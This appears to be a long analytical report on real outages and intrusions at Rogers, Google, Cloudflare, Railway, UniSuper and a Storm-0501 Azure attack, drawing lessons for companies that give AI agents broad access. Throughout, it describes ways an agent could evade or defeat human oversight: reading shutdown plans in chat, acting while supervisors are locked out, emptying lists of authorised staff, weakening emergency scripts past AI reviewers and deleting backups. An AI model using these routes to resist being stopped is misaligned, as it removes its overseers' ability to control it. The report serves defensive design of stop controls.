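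At 4:43 a.m., during an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core of the network. A flood of routing information then overwhelmed the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. The management network that Rogers used for troubleshooting and repair ran over the same core, and the network operations centre had no backup link from another carrier, so technicians had to travel to the equipment, as they did at Facebook.

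They also had trouble talking to each other, because most of them used Rogers for their phones and home internet. Rogers planned to call a crisis team together in a major incident, but many of the team's members were unreachable. Staff took just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from competing carriers to its remote sites so that people there could phone the crisis team.

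Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Engineers could not read the error logs on the failed routers at first, and Rogers had made several changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. They concentrated on the core routers, although the fault came from the routers that fed them. They also could not rule out an attack, and at 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer warned counterparts at two other carriers, Bell and TELUS, of possible cyberattacks.

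Rogers also had an automated check that should have caught the change. The company had rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating as each phase succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so the change needed neither laboratory testing nor approval from senior staff. Xona Partners call this an oversight, because changes to routing filters deserve close scrutiny however well the earlier phases went. An organisation could easily make the same mistake with an agent by relaxing supervision after a run of good work. The level of checking should depend on what a change could break, because a hundred successful changes to web servers are poor evidence about the agent's first change to the network that engineers need for repairs.

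Facebook's DNS servers withdrew from the network while they still worked, when it would have been better to stay. Rogers' mobile network failed in the opposite way. Its radio masts kept transmitting after the core had gone, when it would have been better to stop, so many customers' phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete calls and did not switch to another carrier for 911 calls. No fixed rule about what an isolated component should do is safe in every outage, which is a reason to give people a way to override the rule without going through the component.

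Rogers lacked automatic rollback, which can restore a router without anyone having access to it. The router returns to its earlier settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a set time, so it undoes any change that cuts the engineer off. Xona Partners are unsure whether this would have helped on the routers where the fault began. It would protect less against an agent, which could confirm its own change before anybody noticed the damage. Requiring the confirmation to come from outside, over the repair network, would restore most of the benefit and also test that network at every change.

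Rogers has since built a management network that is physically separate from the core, bought backup links from other carriers and given its incident staff phones that do not depend on Rogers. The regulator, the CRTC, accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had dealt with the cause, and reported the company's confirmation that it had also carried out the reviewers' further recommendations. None of these fixes is technically difficult. Xona Partners inferred from the lack of backup links that Rogers had never thoroughly practised its disaster plan.

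### Google 2012: the combination was in the failed system

Stored credentials can have the same kind of shared dependency as networks. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) opens with an outage of a password manager that Google's staff used to share secrets. On 27 September 2012, the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. So many people looked it up that the main copy of the password manager stopped responding. The system diverted the traffic to the second copy, which also failed under the load.

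The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without one. Restarting it required a smart card, and Google kept the cards in safes at several offices. Colleagues in Australia could not open their safe because its combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there, but the card from that safe produced an error. The Australian team then had its safe drilled open, which took an hour, and got the same error with those cards. After another hour, somebody realised that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

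As Adkins and colleagues tell it, each safeguard was reasonable. The smart card presumably kept a thief who copied the password manager's files from starting it elsewhere. The safes protected the cards, and a password manager is a natural place to store a combination. Nobody had noticed that starting the password manager required a card locked in a safe whose combination was in the password manager. Copies in other offices did not help the Australians, because the combination was stored only there.

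An agent makes this chain more fragile. If it can read the password manager, it can learn the combination, though it still can't open the safe. If it can also write to the password manager, it can lock people out of the safe by deleting the entry or replacing the number during a routine password change. A sealed paper copy in another building would prevent both, provided nobody puts a photo of it in the company's shared files. The drill also shows an advantage of mechanical locks. People who lose a safe's combination can still get in eventually, which isn't possible with an encrypted file whose only key is lost.

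In a later chapter of the same book, Joyner and colleagues give a stricter rule that emergency credentials must not depend on the company's usual login service. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, ran into this kind of dependency in its own outages. Joyner and colleagues also call short-lived credentials a "time bomb" in an outage that outlasts them, though security teams like them because a stolen one soon stops working. If a company issues them on a fixed schedule, an outage may begin just before they expire. Emergency credentials therefore have to last longer than any outage the company expects, which also gives a thief longer to use them. That gives a company with agents one more reason to keep such credentials on hardware and off any disk.

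The same chapter covers the case where an intruder is reading the responders' chat. An AI agent may well already be in the company's chat system as a helpful participant with access to every channel, so it could read any plan to shut it down that responders discussed there. Even telephone conferences increasingly run over the internet, so a separate phone number doesn't prove that the system is separate. Rogers' foreign SIM cards were a better solution, and would have been better still if staff had been carrying them before the outage.

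### Strong doors when the fault is still acting

Janardhan ended the account of Facebook's outage by defending the slow repair. The hardening that keeps intruders out had also delayed the company's own engineers, and Janardhan thought this worth it because the hardening protects Facebook every day and slows repairs only in rare events. The argument is sound, but it explains only why work inside the data centres was slow, not why engineers had to go there. A truly independent repair network with equally strict login might have saved the journey, though it would have added one more entrance to guard. Rogers lost hours because it lacked SIM cards and backup links, and lacking them did not make the company more secure.

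The argument also assumes that the damage has stopped. By the time Facebook's engineers set out, the backbone was down and nothing was making it worse. Each hour of delay added roughly another hour to the outage, so the losses grew at a fairly steady rate. Communications of the ACM repeats an estimate of about $60 million for the whole outage. An agent that is still acting may delete a database in the first hour and the last backup in the second, and after that even a fast repair cannot bring the data back. It may also undo the engineers' repairs as they make them. Locked doors delay the engineers but not the agent, which is already inside the system.

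Loosening the checks on emergency access when normal access fails would be a mistake, because an agent able to break normal access could then let itself in. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on the Google book, gives the example of an electronic lock. A lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape from the building, but where a burglar might cut the power, the lock has to stay shut.

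A better response is to separate stopping the agent from repairing the system. Repair requires broad permissions, so a slow, strict process for granting access is appropriate. Stopping an agent requires only permission to revoke its credentials and shut down the machines it runs on. Someone who misused that permission could cause an outage but could not read data or take control of anything. One on-call engineer could therefore be allowed to stop an agent without travelling or getting a second person's approval, as long as no agent can reach or disable the engineer's access.

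Cutting the network is a poor substitute for a stop control. It will probably halt an agent whose model runs in another company's data centre. But if the model and its tools are in the same building as the databases, the agent can keep working while people outside, like Facebook's engineers during the outage, can neither see what is happening nor log in. A stop control has to reach the agent's own machines by a route that still works when the main network fails. Revoking credentials may not be enough either, because some systems accept a token until it expires.

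Stopping the agents also has risks. Joyner and colleagues warn that a hasty clean-up can tip off an intruder, who may then hide or do worse, and investigators sometimes prefer to watch for a while. Watching is much harder to justify when an agent can send a destructive request every few seconds. The risk of stopping is more serious for a company whose agents keep its services running, since this could cause an outage even if the agents had nothing to do with the fault. Such a company needs enough people who can run the essential services by hand while they find out whether the agents were involved.

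## Cloudflare 2025–2026: emergency access rebuilt after two outages

Cloudflare protects its own systems with the login and traffic-filtering services it sells, so a failure in its network can take away the tools its engineers need to repair it. This happened twice in late 2025, and Cloudflare then rebuilt its emergency access so that more people could use it.

### Locked out by its own products

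On 18 November 2025, most traffic through Cloudflare's core network stopped. The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traces the failure in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan published a month later, gives a shorter duration of about two hours and ten minutes and does not explain the difference.

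An emergency control triggered the outage of 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Engineers wanted to turn off some test rules and used a killswitch built for disabling faulty rules quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). They followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The change reached every server within seconds. A company that builds a stop control for its agents should therefore test it on every kind of agent it runs.

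According to Cloudflare, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both outages, and some internal systems had also failed. The company does not name the tools or say how much time it lost, but Prince's timeline gives some idea of the problem. Cloudflare Access, which checks users' identities before letting them into an application, rejected most new logins until 13:05, when engineers made it bypass the faulty software. People who had already logged in could continue working. Changes to Access's settings failed or took effect very slowly during that time, so an administrator could not have relied on relaxing the login rules to get in.

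Like the staff at Rogers, the engineers suspected an attack at first. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and Prince writes that this misled some of the team.

### A login page that needed the failed network

In November, most Cloudflare customers were also locked out of the dashboard, the website they use to manage its services. The login page uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks that visitors are human, and Turnstile did not load. These customers could not log in to make urgent changes, such as sending their traffic around Cloudflare. This is a circular dependency, because they needed Cloudflare's network to stop using it. Even after traffic recovered, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard from about 14:40 to 15:30, which shows that an emergency login needs enough capacity for everyone who will try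 it at once.

The same dependency had failed five months earlier. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an outage of two hours and 28 minutes that began in the storage behind Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products rely on. Customers had three ways to log in to the dashboard, and all three failed because each depended on Workers KV. Google logins used it directly, password logins relied on it through Turnstile, and logins through a company's own sign-in service relied on it through Access.

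Access rejected every login attempt that day because it denies entry when it cannot verify a user's identity. Customers who had put an emergency account behind Access could not use that account either. Cloudflare's WARP software, which routes traffic from employees' laptops through Cloudflare's network, has an emergency override that disconnects it. The override also depended on Workers KV and failed when Workers KV did.

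Most of the remedies that Hartman and Desai list concern the storage. In November, however, Workers KV failed because the software in front of it crashed, not because of a storage fault. Cloudflare had also promised in June to make each product withstand the loss of any single component, but the login page evidently still could not, because the storage repairs had not removed its dependency on Workers KV.

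Programs kept more access than people in both outages. In June most open dashboard sessions stopped working, but the main API kept running, and Access still admitted programs that presented a token. In November anyone with an open session or a token could still make changes. However, the API is not a guaranteed fallback. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the dashboard and a set of related APIs were wholly or partly down together for an hour on 12 September.

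Such an outage can therefore lock out an agent's supervisors while the agent, which already holds a token, keeps working. Access can also record the commands typed in a remote server session, but it could not save those records while Workers KV was down in June. An agent in such a session could have changed the server without leaving that record.

A company can keep a token in a safe so that people, like programs, still have access when the login page fails. The company's control for stopping agents must also work without the login page.

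### From a handful of people to a drill with 200

Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that it had finished the rebuild. It first audited the tools engineers need to monitor the network, find faults and change live systems. It then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies that relay connections to systems engineers cannot reach directly. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency paths, which gave them few tools. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill on 7 April 2026.

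A drill of that size can find faults that a test of two emergency accounts would miss, such as people who never received a key or a proxy that cannot handle 200 connections. But Cloudflare does not say how many participants got in, how long they took, or whether it switched off its normal login products for the day. Whether those products were off matters most, as Facebook's partial drills showed.

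Wider emergency access should make repairs faster, because a handful of people may be asleep or may not know the system that has failed. It also gives an agent more to find, though how much more depends on what each added person or tool leaves where the agent can read it. Hardware keys carried by two hundred people would give an agent nothing to copy, but a single password written into an emergency script could be enough to let it in.

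The scripts are hard to hide from agents that work on the company's code. An agent that reads one will learn where the emergency entrance is, which is tolerable if the script does nothing until a person touches a hardware key. Proxies are a harder problem because they must be ready when the main route fails, and a proxy that is always on is another entrance to guard. It should require the same hardware key, and the agents' machines should have no network route to it.

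Emergency access is harder for an agent to disable when more people have it. An agent with enough rights can delete two accounts in seconds, but it would need to do much more to shut out 200 people who hold separate credentials. That protection is lost if all 200 depend on one list of authorised staff, because the agent can empty the list. A company that widens access should therefore give at least a few people credentials that the affected service can check on its own, without relying on any shared list.

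Cloudflare does not say whether one person can use all 18 paths. Limiting each person to a few services would reduce the damage from a stolen credential, but would slow the response if the right person is away. *Code Orange* describes break-glass procedures as letting certain individuals raise their privileges under certain circumstances, which is compatible with such limits. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records in which an approved emergency request produces a signed token that specifies what its holder may see and for how long. A separate controller enforces both limits.

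### When staff use the override every day

Hospitals have long given emergency access to large numbers of staff, because patients can be harmed when staff can't open their records. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its normal permissions. Staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Many chose a preset reason or typed an uninformative one, and the log was too large to feasibly check for misuse.

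*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) summarises Rostad's later doctoral thesis, the source of these figures. At eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used the general exception 54,096 times in one month, or about 225 times a day at each hospital. This accounted for 17% of all record openings. The system also had a separate function for genuine emergencies, which staff used only 67 times.

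The second number is evidence that emergency access does not always become routine, although people often cite hospital overrides as proof that it does. The general exception covered legitimate work that the permission rules did not provide for, such as treating a patient from another department. The emergency function was stricter. Such functions usually require a reason and the user's password, and open only part of the record for a limited time. Under Norwegian guidelines, hospitals should also follow up every use. Staff seem to have routinely used the easier override because their ordinary permissions did not fit their work. Use of the stricter one may have stayed rare partly because staff could use the easier one instead.

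If that reading is right, strict rules alone cannot keep use of the emergency path rare, because engineers whose everyday permissions are too narrow will use whatever access works. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the log were a good starting point for identifying missing ordinary rights. A company could check for missing rights in the same way after every use of its emergency path, even the harmless ones.

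The habit persisted in Norway. Hystad cites a 2008 project at Oslo's Rikshospitalet hospital, where exceptions accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the most frequent users there did not choose their reason deliberately. Hystad's own study questioned panels of clinical users and system administrators in several rounds, and found that staff still used exceptions widely and that nobody followed up the logs systematically. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that staff at hospital trusts had more access than their work required and that the trusts did not check this access systematically.

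Similar behaviour occurs with medicines. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, reports that staff often use the override to skip a pharmacist's check in non-urgent cases. One study it covers suggests that queues at the cabinet encourage nurses to find workarounds. Henry (2025), in *Myth or fact?*, an article for the American Medical Association, notes that some organisations require a break-the-glass step for all patients. Because staff then take the step every time, it cannot alert anybody to an unusual case.

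This would weaken the main safeguard on emergency accounts, the alarm at every use. At 225 uses a day, people stop reading the alerts, and an agent's use would look like all the others. Software can sort through such a log. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which software analysed about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 an especially high score for unusual behaviour. Managers followed up 29 of those. But such software flags departures from normal use, and an agent's use of the emergency path becomes normal once it has happened every day for a month.

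An agent could also pick up the habit faster than a hospital does. If ordinary permissions block an agent's task and an emergency script gets it through, the agent might record the script in its notes as the way to do that job. Other agents that read the notes would then use the script too. The safest rule is to reject agent identities on all emergency paths and treat any agent's attempt to use those paths as a security incident, even if the task was legitimate.

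Large drills need some care for the same reason. When 200 people use emergency access on one day, they set off alarms that everybody expects, so an agent's use could pass as part of the exercise. The organisers can catch this by comparing each recorded use with a list of participants and their scheduled login times.

### Automation and AI reviewers behind the emergency paths

Cloudflare relies on automation to keep the emergency paths working between drills, though it does not describe how. A path that passes its test in April may fail in May because somebody has renamed a server, and an automated check can find this within hours. It would also detect sooner that an agent had broken the path.

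The danger depends on what the automation is allowed to do. A program that only tries each path and reports the result needs very little power, so it can use a test identity that can log in but do nothing else. A program that also repairs the paths, renews credentials or updates the list of authorised people can disable all the paths, and can probably let somebody in. An agent that can edit that program's code, or the settings it reads, gains the same power without holding an emergency credential. The checks can therefore run automatically, but a person should approve the repairs. This is slower, but repairs should be needed only occasionally, and the rest of the company can keep working while they wait for approval.

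Cloudflare has also written its engineering rules into what it calls the Codex. Human experts propose the standards, and AI reviewers check every code change against the resulting rules. If a reviewer flags a change that may break a rule, a person must give it additional review. This division of work is sensible as long as the AI reviewer can only add a check, because the ordinary checks remain if it misses something. It becomes riskier if people begin to treat the absence of a flag as approval.

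According to Cloudflare, enforcing these rules earlier would have stopped the code behind both outages before release. That is plausible, because both involved software that crashed on input its programmers had not expected, and a reviewer can spot this pattern in a few lines. The login problem is harder to find by reviewing code, because putting Turnstile on a login page is not a coding error. A reviewer looking at one change would have to know what Turnstile depends on, what those systems depend on, and who needs to log in when Turnstile fails. Switching Turnstile off in a drill would reveal the problem immediately.

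The Codex applies to Cloudflare's entire codebase, so the AI reviewers presumably read the emergency scripts too. This does little harm if the scripts contain no credentials. But an agent with permission to change the scripts, or the rules that the reviewers apply, could weaken an emergency path and have the change pass review. A person who understands the path should approve every change to those scripts or rules, whether or not an AI reviewer has flagged it.

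Cloudflare also uses agents to analyse incidents. These agents may well find a fault faster than people can, but if an agent may have caused the incident, responders need to be able to read the logs themselves. The next large drill could include an hour in which engineers have to find the fault without AI help.

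## Railway 2026: an automated suspension by the cloud provider

Cloudflare owned the network that had failed, so it could restore its own access. A company that rents its infrastructure also depends on the provider keeping its account open. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the production account of Railway, a hosting company. The outage lasted about eight hours, and at its worst nobody could reach any application that Railway hosted. Railway also hosted the PocketOS database that a coding agent deleted that year.

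TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Railway had more than three million users, and The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning* reports that the company was paying Google about $2 million a month.

### Regaining the account and regaining the service

Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), who work at Railway, set out the timeline in *Incident Report: May 19, 2026*. Automated monitoring paged the on-call engineers at 22:10 UTC because Railway's API was failing its health checks. A minute later the dashboard was returning errors and users could not log in. At 22:19 the engineers found that Google had suspended Railway's account. At 22:22 they filed an urgent ticket and contacted their account manager at Google. They had the account back at 22:29, but everything that ran in it was still down.

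| Time (UTC) | What Railway had back |
|---|---|
| 22:29 | Access to the account |
| 23:09 | The first disk |
| 23:54 | All disks |
| 01:30 | The first virtual machines |
| 01:38 | The network, and with it some customer traffic |
| 02:55 | The dashboard |
| 04:00 | The API and logins, confirmed as working |
| 06:14 | Enough of the remaining workloads to move from repair to monitoring |

Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, ten minutes after the first alarm and one minute after the engineers had identified it as the cause. Either that time is wrong or it marks a later step in a suspension that was already shutting services down. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) quotes a Railway engineer, Angelo Saraceno, who dated the first signs of trouble to around 22:00. The suspension had therefore probably taken effect by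 22:10, and Railway regained its account about 19 minutes later.

Saraceno also complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage, which is hard to reconcile with access returning at 22:29. Perhaps the account manager got the suspension lifted quickly, and the hour was the wait for engineers who could repair disks and networks.

Regaining the account took a small part of the outage. It let administrators manage their systems again, but those systems still had to be brought back. At 00:39 the disks were ready, but Railway was still waiting for Google's network. Later, GitHub, the code-hosting site many Railway users log in through, received so many retried requests that it began limiting them and locked some users out again. A company that tests its emergency accounts should also time how long it takes to get a stopped service running after signing in.

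The suspended resources looked deleted to Railway's engineers. They would have looked much the same if an agent with full rights had deleted everything. Responders in that position have to decide whether to start restoring from backups and whether to stop their agents. A copy of the audit log kept with another provider would help, because they could check it for deletion requests.

### Why Railway's own machines became unreachable

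Most of Railway's hosting did not depend on Google's machines. According to Railway's *What we know so far May 19th 2026* (2026), the company runs its own hardware, called Metal, at eight sites and had added capacity from AWS and Google at the start of the year. When Railway moved fully onto Metal in March 2025, it left its API and database with Google. It considered the risk acceptable and had not expected automated enforcement to remove its account.

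When a visitor opens an application on Railway, the request first reaches a proxy at the edge of the network, which looks up which machine runs that application. The proxies get this information from Railway's network control plane, which ran in Google Cloud, and keep a temporary copy. After the suspension they worked from their copies, so applications on Metal and AWS stayed online. At 22:35, six minutes after Railway regained its account, the copies began to expire. The proxies could not fetch new ones, so visitors got "not found" errors for applications that were still running.

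Railway had prepared for other failures. Redundant fibre links joined Metal, AWS and Google, and Railway had tested on live traffic that the control plane could lose several machines without users noticing. But all those machines were in one Google account. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* points out that spreading systems over several zones or regions of one provider offers no protection when the provider suspends the account.

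Railway had also had a warning in April 2025, when maintenance at Google took its routing database offline for ten minutes (Chen, 2025, *Incident Report: April 23rd, 2025*). Some control-plane servers crashed, lost the routes they held in memory and could not reload them. Railway promised separate control planes for each region and a persistent copy of the routes as a fallback. Khanduri and De Arkland do not say how much of this was in place a year later.

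The proxies could have kept using their last known routes until they received new ones. An old route may send visitors to a machine that now runs something else, which is a serious fault for a host with many customers, but few applications move while nobody can deploy. The same approach would be dangerous for a list of valid credentials. If servers kept using the last list they received, an agent could keep using a token that the company had since revoked.

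Railway now plans to spread copies of its database across AWS and Metal, so that the remaining copies can keep working if one cloud becomes unavailable. It will keep Google only as a fallback for the systems that carry customers' traffic. These changes should prevent a repeat of the May outage, but they won't protect against an agent with permission to delete records in the database, because every copy would apply the deletion.

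### A lockout above every credential

Neither a better emergency credential nor an independent network would have lifted Railway's suspension, though one or the other could have shortened the outages in the earlier cases. An administrator with a hardware key from a safe could at most have signed in to an account where everything was shut down. The provider's automation can override every credential the customer owns, so Railway's last recovery path was a support ticket and a personal contact.

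That path works much less well for customers without an account manager. *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again* reports that SSLMate, a far smaller company, received automated emails twelve hours after it lost access to its console. The emails said Google had "reinstated" its projects, but the console stayed closed for another seven hours. Nobody told SSLMate the reason for the suspension. Google's help page for suspended projects promises a reply to most appeals within two business days, so a customer who appeals on a Friday evening might hear nothing until Tuesday.

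Google has not publicly explained Railway's suspension. TechRadar learned that Google had detected a surge of abuse across many accounts, mostly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users beforehand, but Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers first. TechRadar does not establish that Railway was among those warned, and a warning could have gone to an address nobody reads. Saraceno's theory was that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule.

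An agent could trigger such a rule with modest rights. If the agent can start virtual machines, an attacker who hijacks it could use them to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that writes code might accidentally publish a credential, which Google also looks for. In either case, the provider could lock the company out even though the agent never touched an emergency account. A firm limit on how many machines agents can start would reduce the risk.

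Google advises customers to monitor the email address of the project's owner. Many companies would let an agent sort that mailbox, and the agent might misfile a warning from Google as a newsletter. Warnings from the provider should therefore also go to a person, through a mailbox that no agent can edit.

The provider's power to suspend accounts could also help in an emergency. The suspension stopped every Railway machine at Google while leaving the disks intact, and an agent running on those machines could not have prevented it. A company could ask its provider whether it will suspend an account on request, how quickly, and how to get it reopened. The company would need to try this on a test account first, because Railway's experience suggests that restarting takes much longer than stopping. A suspension wouldn't stop agents that run elsewhere.

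### Which backups saved UniSuper

Two years earlier, in May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the private cloud that ran the core systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. "Private cloud" is Google's term for a set of machines reserved for one customer. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that members could not use the fund's online services for nine days.

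Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to a mistake made more than a year earlier. In early 2023, Google staff set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, after which it deleted the private cloud automatically. Google would have notified UniSuper before a deletion that UniSuper had requested, but this safeguard did not cover deletions caused by Google's own mistakes, so no notice went out.

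UniSuper had kept a duplicate, but the deletion removed that too. In a joint statement with Google Cloud on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said the duplicates were in two geographies. Google later said the private cloud was in two zones of a single region. Using two zones may have protected UniSuper against a fire in one building, but both belonged to the private cloud that Google's system deleted.

According to the joint statement, backups held with "an additional service provider" limited data loss and sped up the restoration. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* concludes from this that UniSuper would have lost all its data without a copy outside Google. Google's later account weakens that conclusion, because backups in Google's own storage service, in the same region, had survived. Google calls those backups and another company's backup software "instrumental"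 in the recovery. UniSuper may have had copies in both places, or "an additional service provider" may have meant the company that supplied the software. The two accounts agree only that backups outside the deleted private cloud made the recovery possible.

UniSuper's backups in Google's storage survived because the deletion affected only one private cloud in its Google account. A suspension like Railway's would make such backups inaccessible until Google lifted it. InfoQ reports that Railway's customers similarly could not retrieve their database backups while Railway's dashboard and API were down. Railway's outage is therefore stronger evidence for keeping a copy with another company than UniSuper's, although people usually cite UniSuper's.

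### What a customer can prepare

A second provider helps only if the company can switch to it without the first. Railway was already using three sets of infrastructure. *Use Railway for Speed, Keep a Google-Native Escape Hatch*, a post on Railway's forum, suggests keeping a version of the application ready to deploy elsewhere, with its settings, build commands, database details and instructions for redirecting the domain written down. This is far cheaper than running everything twice. The post proposes Google's services as the fallback, which would help if only Railway's account were closed. But Google's action in May affected many accounts at once, so a different company is safer.

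The data is harder to prepare than the application. If the company copies its database to the second provider once a night, it may lose up to a day's work when it switches. An agent that administers both providers can destroy both versions, so the copy has to be out of the agents' reach, in an account with its own administrators and emergency credentials.

Users also have to find the new location. If the company registers its domain and runs its DNS with a third firm, it can direct visitors to the second provider while the first is unavailable. It must be able to log in to its account at that firm without email or a login service from the suspended account. Other networks store DNS answers for a period that the domain's owner chooses, so the company should set this period to a few minutes before any suspension happens. Agents often have good reasons to edit DNS records, but they should have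 no access to the account where the company registered the domain. People can use that account to move the domain to a different DNS service if an agent has damaged the records.

The last preparation is to agree with the provider on how the customer will prove its identity. Support staff have to rule out an intruder before they restore access. The customer can shorten that check by settling in advance who may ask for the account to be reopened, which telephone numbers the provider will use to call them back, and which documents they will show. An email from an administrator's mailbox should not be enough, because an agent with access to the mailbox could send one. If an agent caused the suspension, the provider will also want evidence that the agent has stopped, which is another reason to keep logs elsewhere. Large customers can probably negotiate such an agreement. A company of SSLMate's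 size may get only the standard appeal form, so it has more reason to keep the second provider ready.

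## Storm-0501, 2025: an intruder with full cloud rights attacks the backups

UniSuper's backups survived because Google's mistake deleted only the private cloud next to them. Backups are harder to protect when whoever deletes the systems also looks for the copies. In August 2025 Microsoft described such an attack by Storm-0501, its name for a criminal group that extorts money from companies. The group gained full control of a large company's Azure cloud, copied the data, and deleted as much as it could, including the means of restoring the data.

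Although no AI agent took part, the attack is good evidence about agents because the intruders had the same rights as an agent running as an administrator, and Microsoft recorded which protections hindered them.

### The account that let them in

Each of the company's several subsidiaries kept a staff directory on its own servers and linked it to Entra. The intruders already controlled one of these directories. They tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but login rules and multifactor authentication stopped them. They found a non-human account (one belonging to no employee) in another subsidiary's directory. It held the Global Administrator role and had no second login factor.

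This account was a copy of one on the company's own servers. The intruders changed the password there, and Entra accepted the new one. At the first sign-in, Entra prompted them to set up a second factor, and they registered their own. Microsoft advises creating emergency accounts only in the cloud and registering a strong login method in advance, which would have prevented both steps.

Microsoft does not say what the account was for. A company that hurriedly gives an agent a user account could easily create a similar one, with a powerful role and no person to touch a hardware key.

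As Global Administrators, the intruders used the setting that opens every Azure subscription and gave themselves the Owner role, which has full control, on all of them. They also created a hidden way to sign in as almost any user. Then they surveyed the company's data and its protections, copied the data out and started deleting.

### What they removed and what held

| Protection | What the intruders did | Outcome |
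|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and other saved copies of disks | Deleted them | Microsoft mentions no protection specific to them |
| Backup vaults | Deleted groups of backed-up systems | Microsoft does not say how much backup data survived |
| Resource locks | Met errors, then deleted several locks | The deletions went ahead |
| Immutable storage | Deleted some of the policies | Other policies held |
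| Soft-deleted encryption keys | Encrypted the remaining data, then deleted the key | The key stayed recoverable |

A snapshot is an ordinary resource in the customer's subscription, so anyone with the Owner role can delete it. It is useful for recovering from a failed update, but it can't be relied on against an intruder who has that role.

Backup vaults keep copies apart from the running systems, but their safeguards depend on the settings. According to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, an attacker with a backup administrator's credentials can still stop backups and delete the data. The attacker can also shorten the soft-delete period, during which a deletion can be undone, unless the customer has made soft delete permanent.

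An Azure resource lock blocks attempts to delete or change a resource. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, a lock overrides any user's permissions, so even an Owner who tries to delete a locked database gets an error. But an Owner can delete the lock. A lock on a storage account also doesn't protect the files inside, so someone could delete them all without removing the lock.

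Immutable storage is meant to keep its contents unchanged until a set date. Microsoft starts every policy that sets such a date unlocked, so that customers can test it. An unlocked policy blocks changes to the data, but an administrator can shorten or delete the policy. Nobody can delete a locked policy, and its period can only get longer. The policies that the intruders deleted must therefore have been unlocked. Those that held were probably locked, although Microsoft does not say so in its account of the attack. Microsoft recommends leaving a policy unlocked only for short tests and locking it, typically within 24 hours.

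The intruders could not delete all the data, so they then tried to make the rest unreadable by encrypting it with a new key of their own and deleting the key. Microsoft says this failed because of soft delete, which keeps a deleted key for 90 days by default. That explanation is incomplete, because the intruders were subscription owners, and Microsoft normally lets owners permanently destroy a deleted key vault by purging it.

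A stricter setting, purge protection, prevents even the owner from permanently deleting a key until the recovery period ends. Microsoft's *Configure customer-managed keys in the same tenant for a new storage account* requires purge protection for encrypting storage with one's own key. The intruders probably had to turn it on before they could use the key, and Microsoft states that nobody, including Microsoft, can turn it off again. But the recovery period can be as short as seven days, so a company should look for deleted keys soon after an attack.

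None of these protections could undo the theft. The intruders used a hijacked account to demand money over Microsoft Teams, and Microsoft does not report whether the company paid.

### Protections that an administrator can remove

A protection does not stop an administrator who can remove it. In this attack, the intruders were able to remove the locks and the unlocked policies because an Owner can delete them. The intruders had started with no role in Azure and gave themselves the ones they needed. To judge a protection, a company therefore has to ask who can switch it off, and then who can obtain that person's rights.

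Microsoft's advice after the attack makes this point less clear. Microsoft recommends resource locks to prevent malicious deletion, although it had just described how the intruders deleted such locks. It also recommends immutable storage without mentioning that somebody has to lock the policy.

Locks still help against accidents. An agent that tries to delete the wrong database gets an error and may stop there. It may also remove the lock, as the intruders did, and it could find a justification in Microsoft's documentation, which tells administrators to remove locks before some routine jobs, such as creating a PostgreSQL database server on a locked network. Agents should therefore have a role that cannot change locks, which rules out Owner.

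They should not be able to create locks either, because a lock in the wrong place can disable a recovery path. A read-only lock on a group of resources prevents anyone from starting or restarting the virtual machines in it. A lock against deletion on the group that Azure's backup service uses eventually makes backups fail, because the service cannot delete old ones.

Storm-0501 is a close comparison for an agent when judging Azure's protections, because Azure applies the same rules to a request whoever sends it. The comparison is weaker for behaviour. Storm-0501 looked for backups because a company that can restore its data has less reason to pay a ransom. An agent that makes a mistake has no such motive, and would destroy a backup only because it was stored beside its target or looked like clutter.

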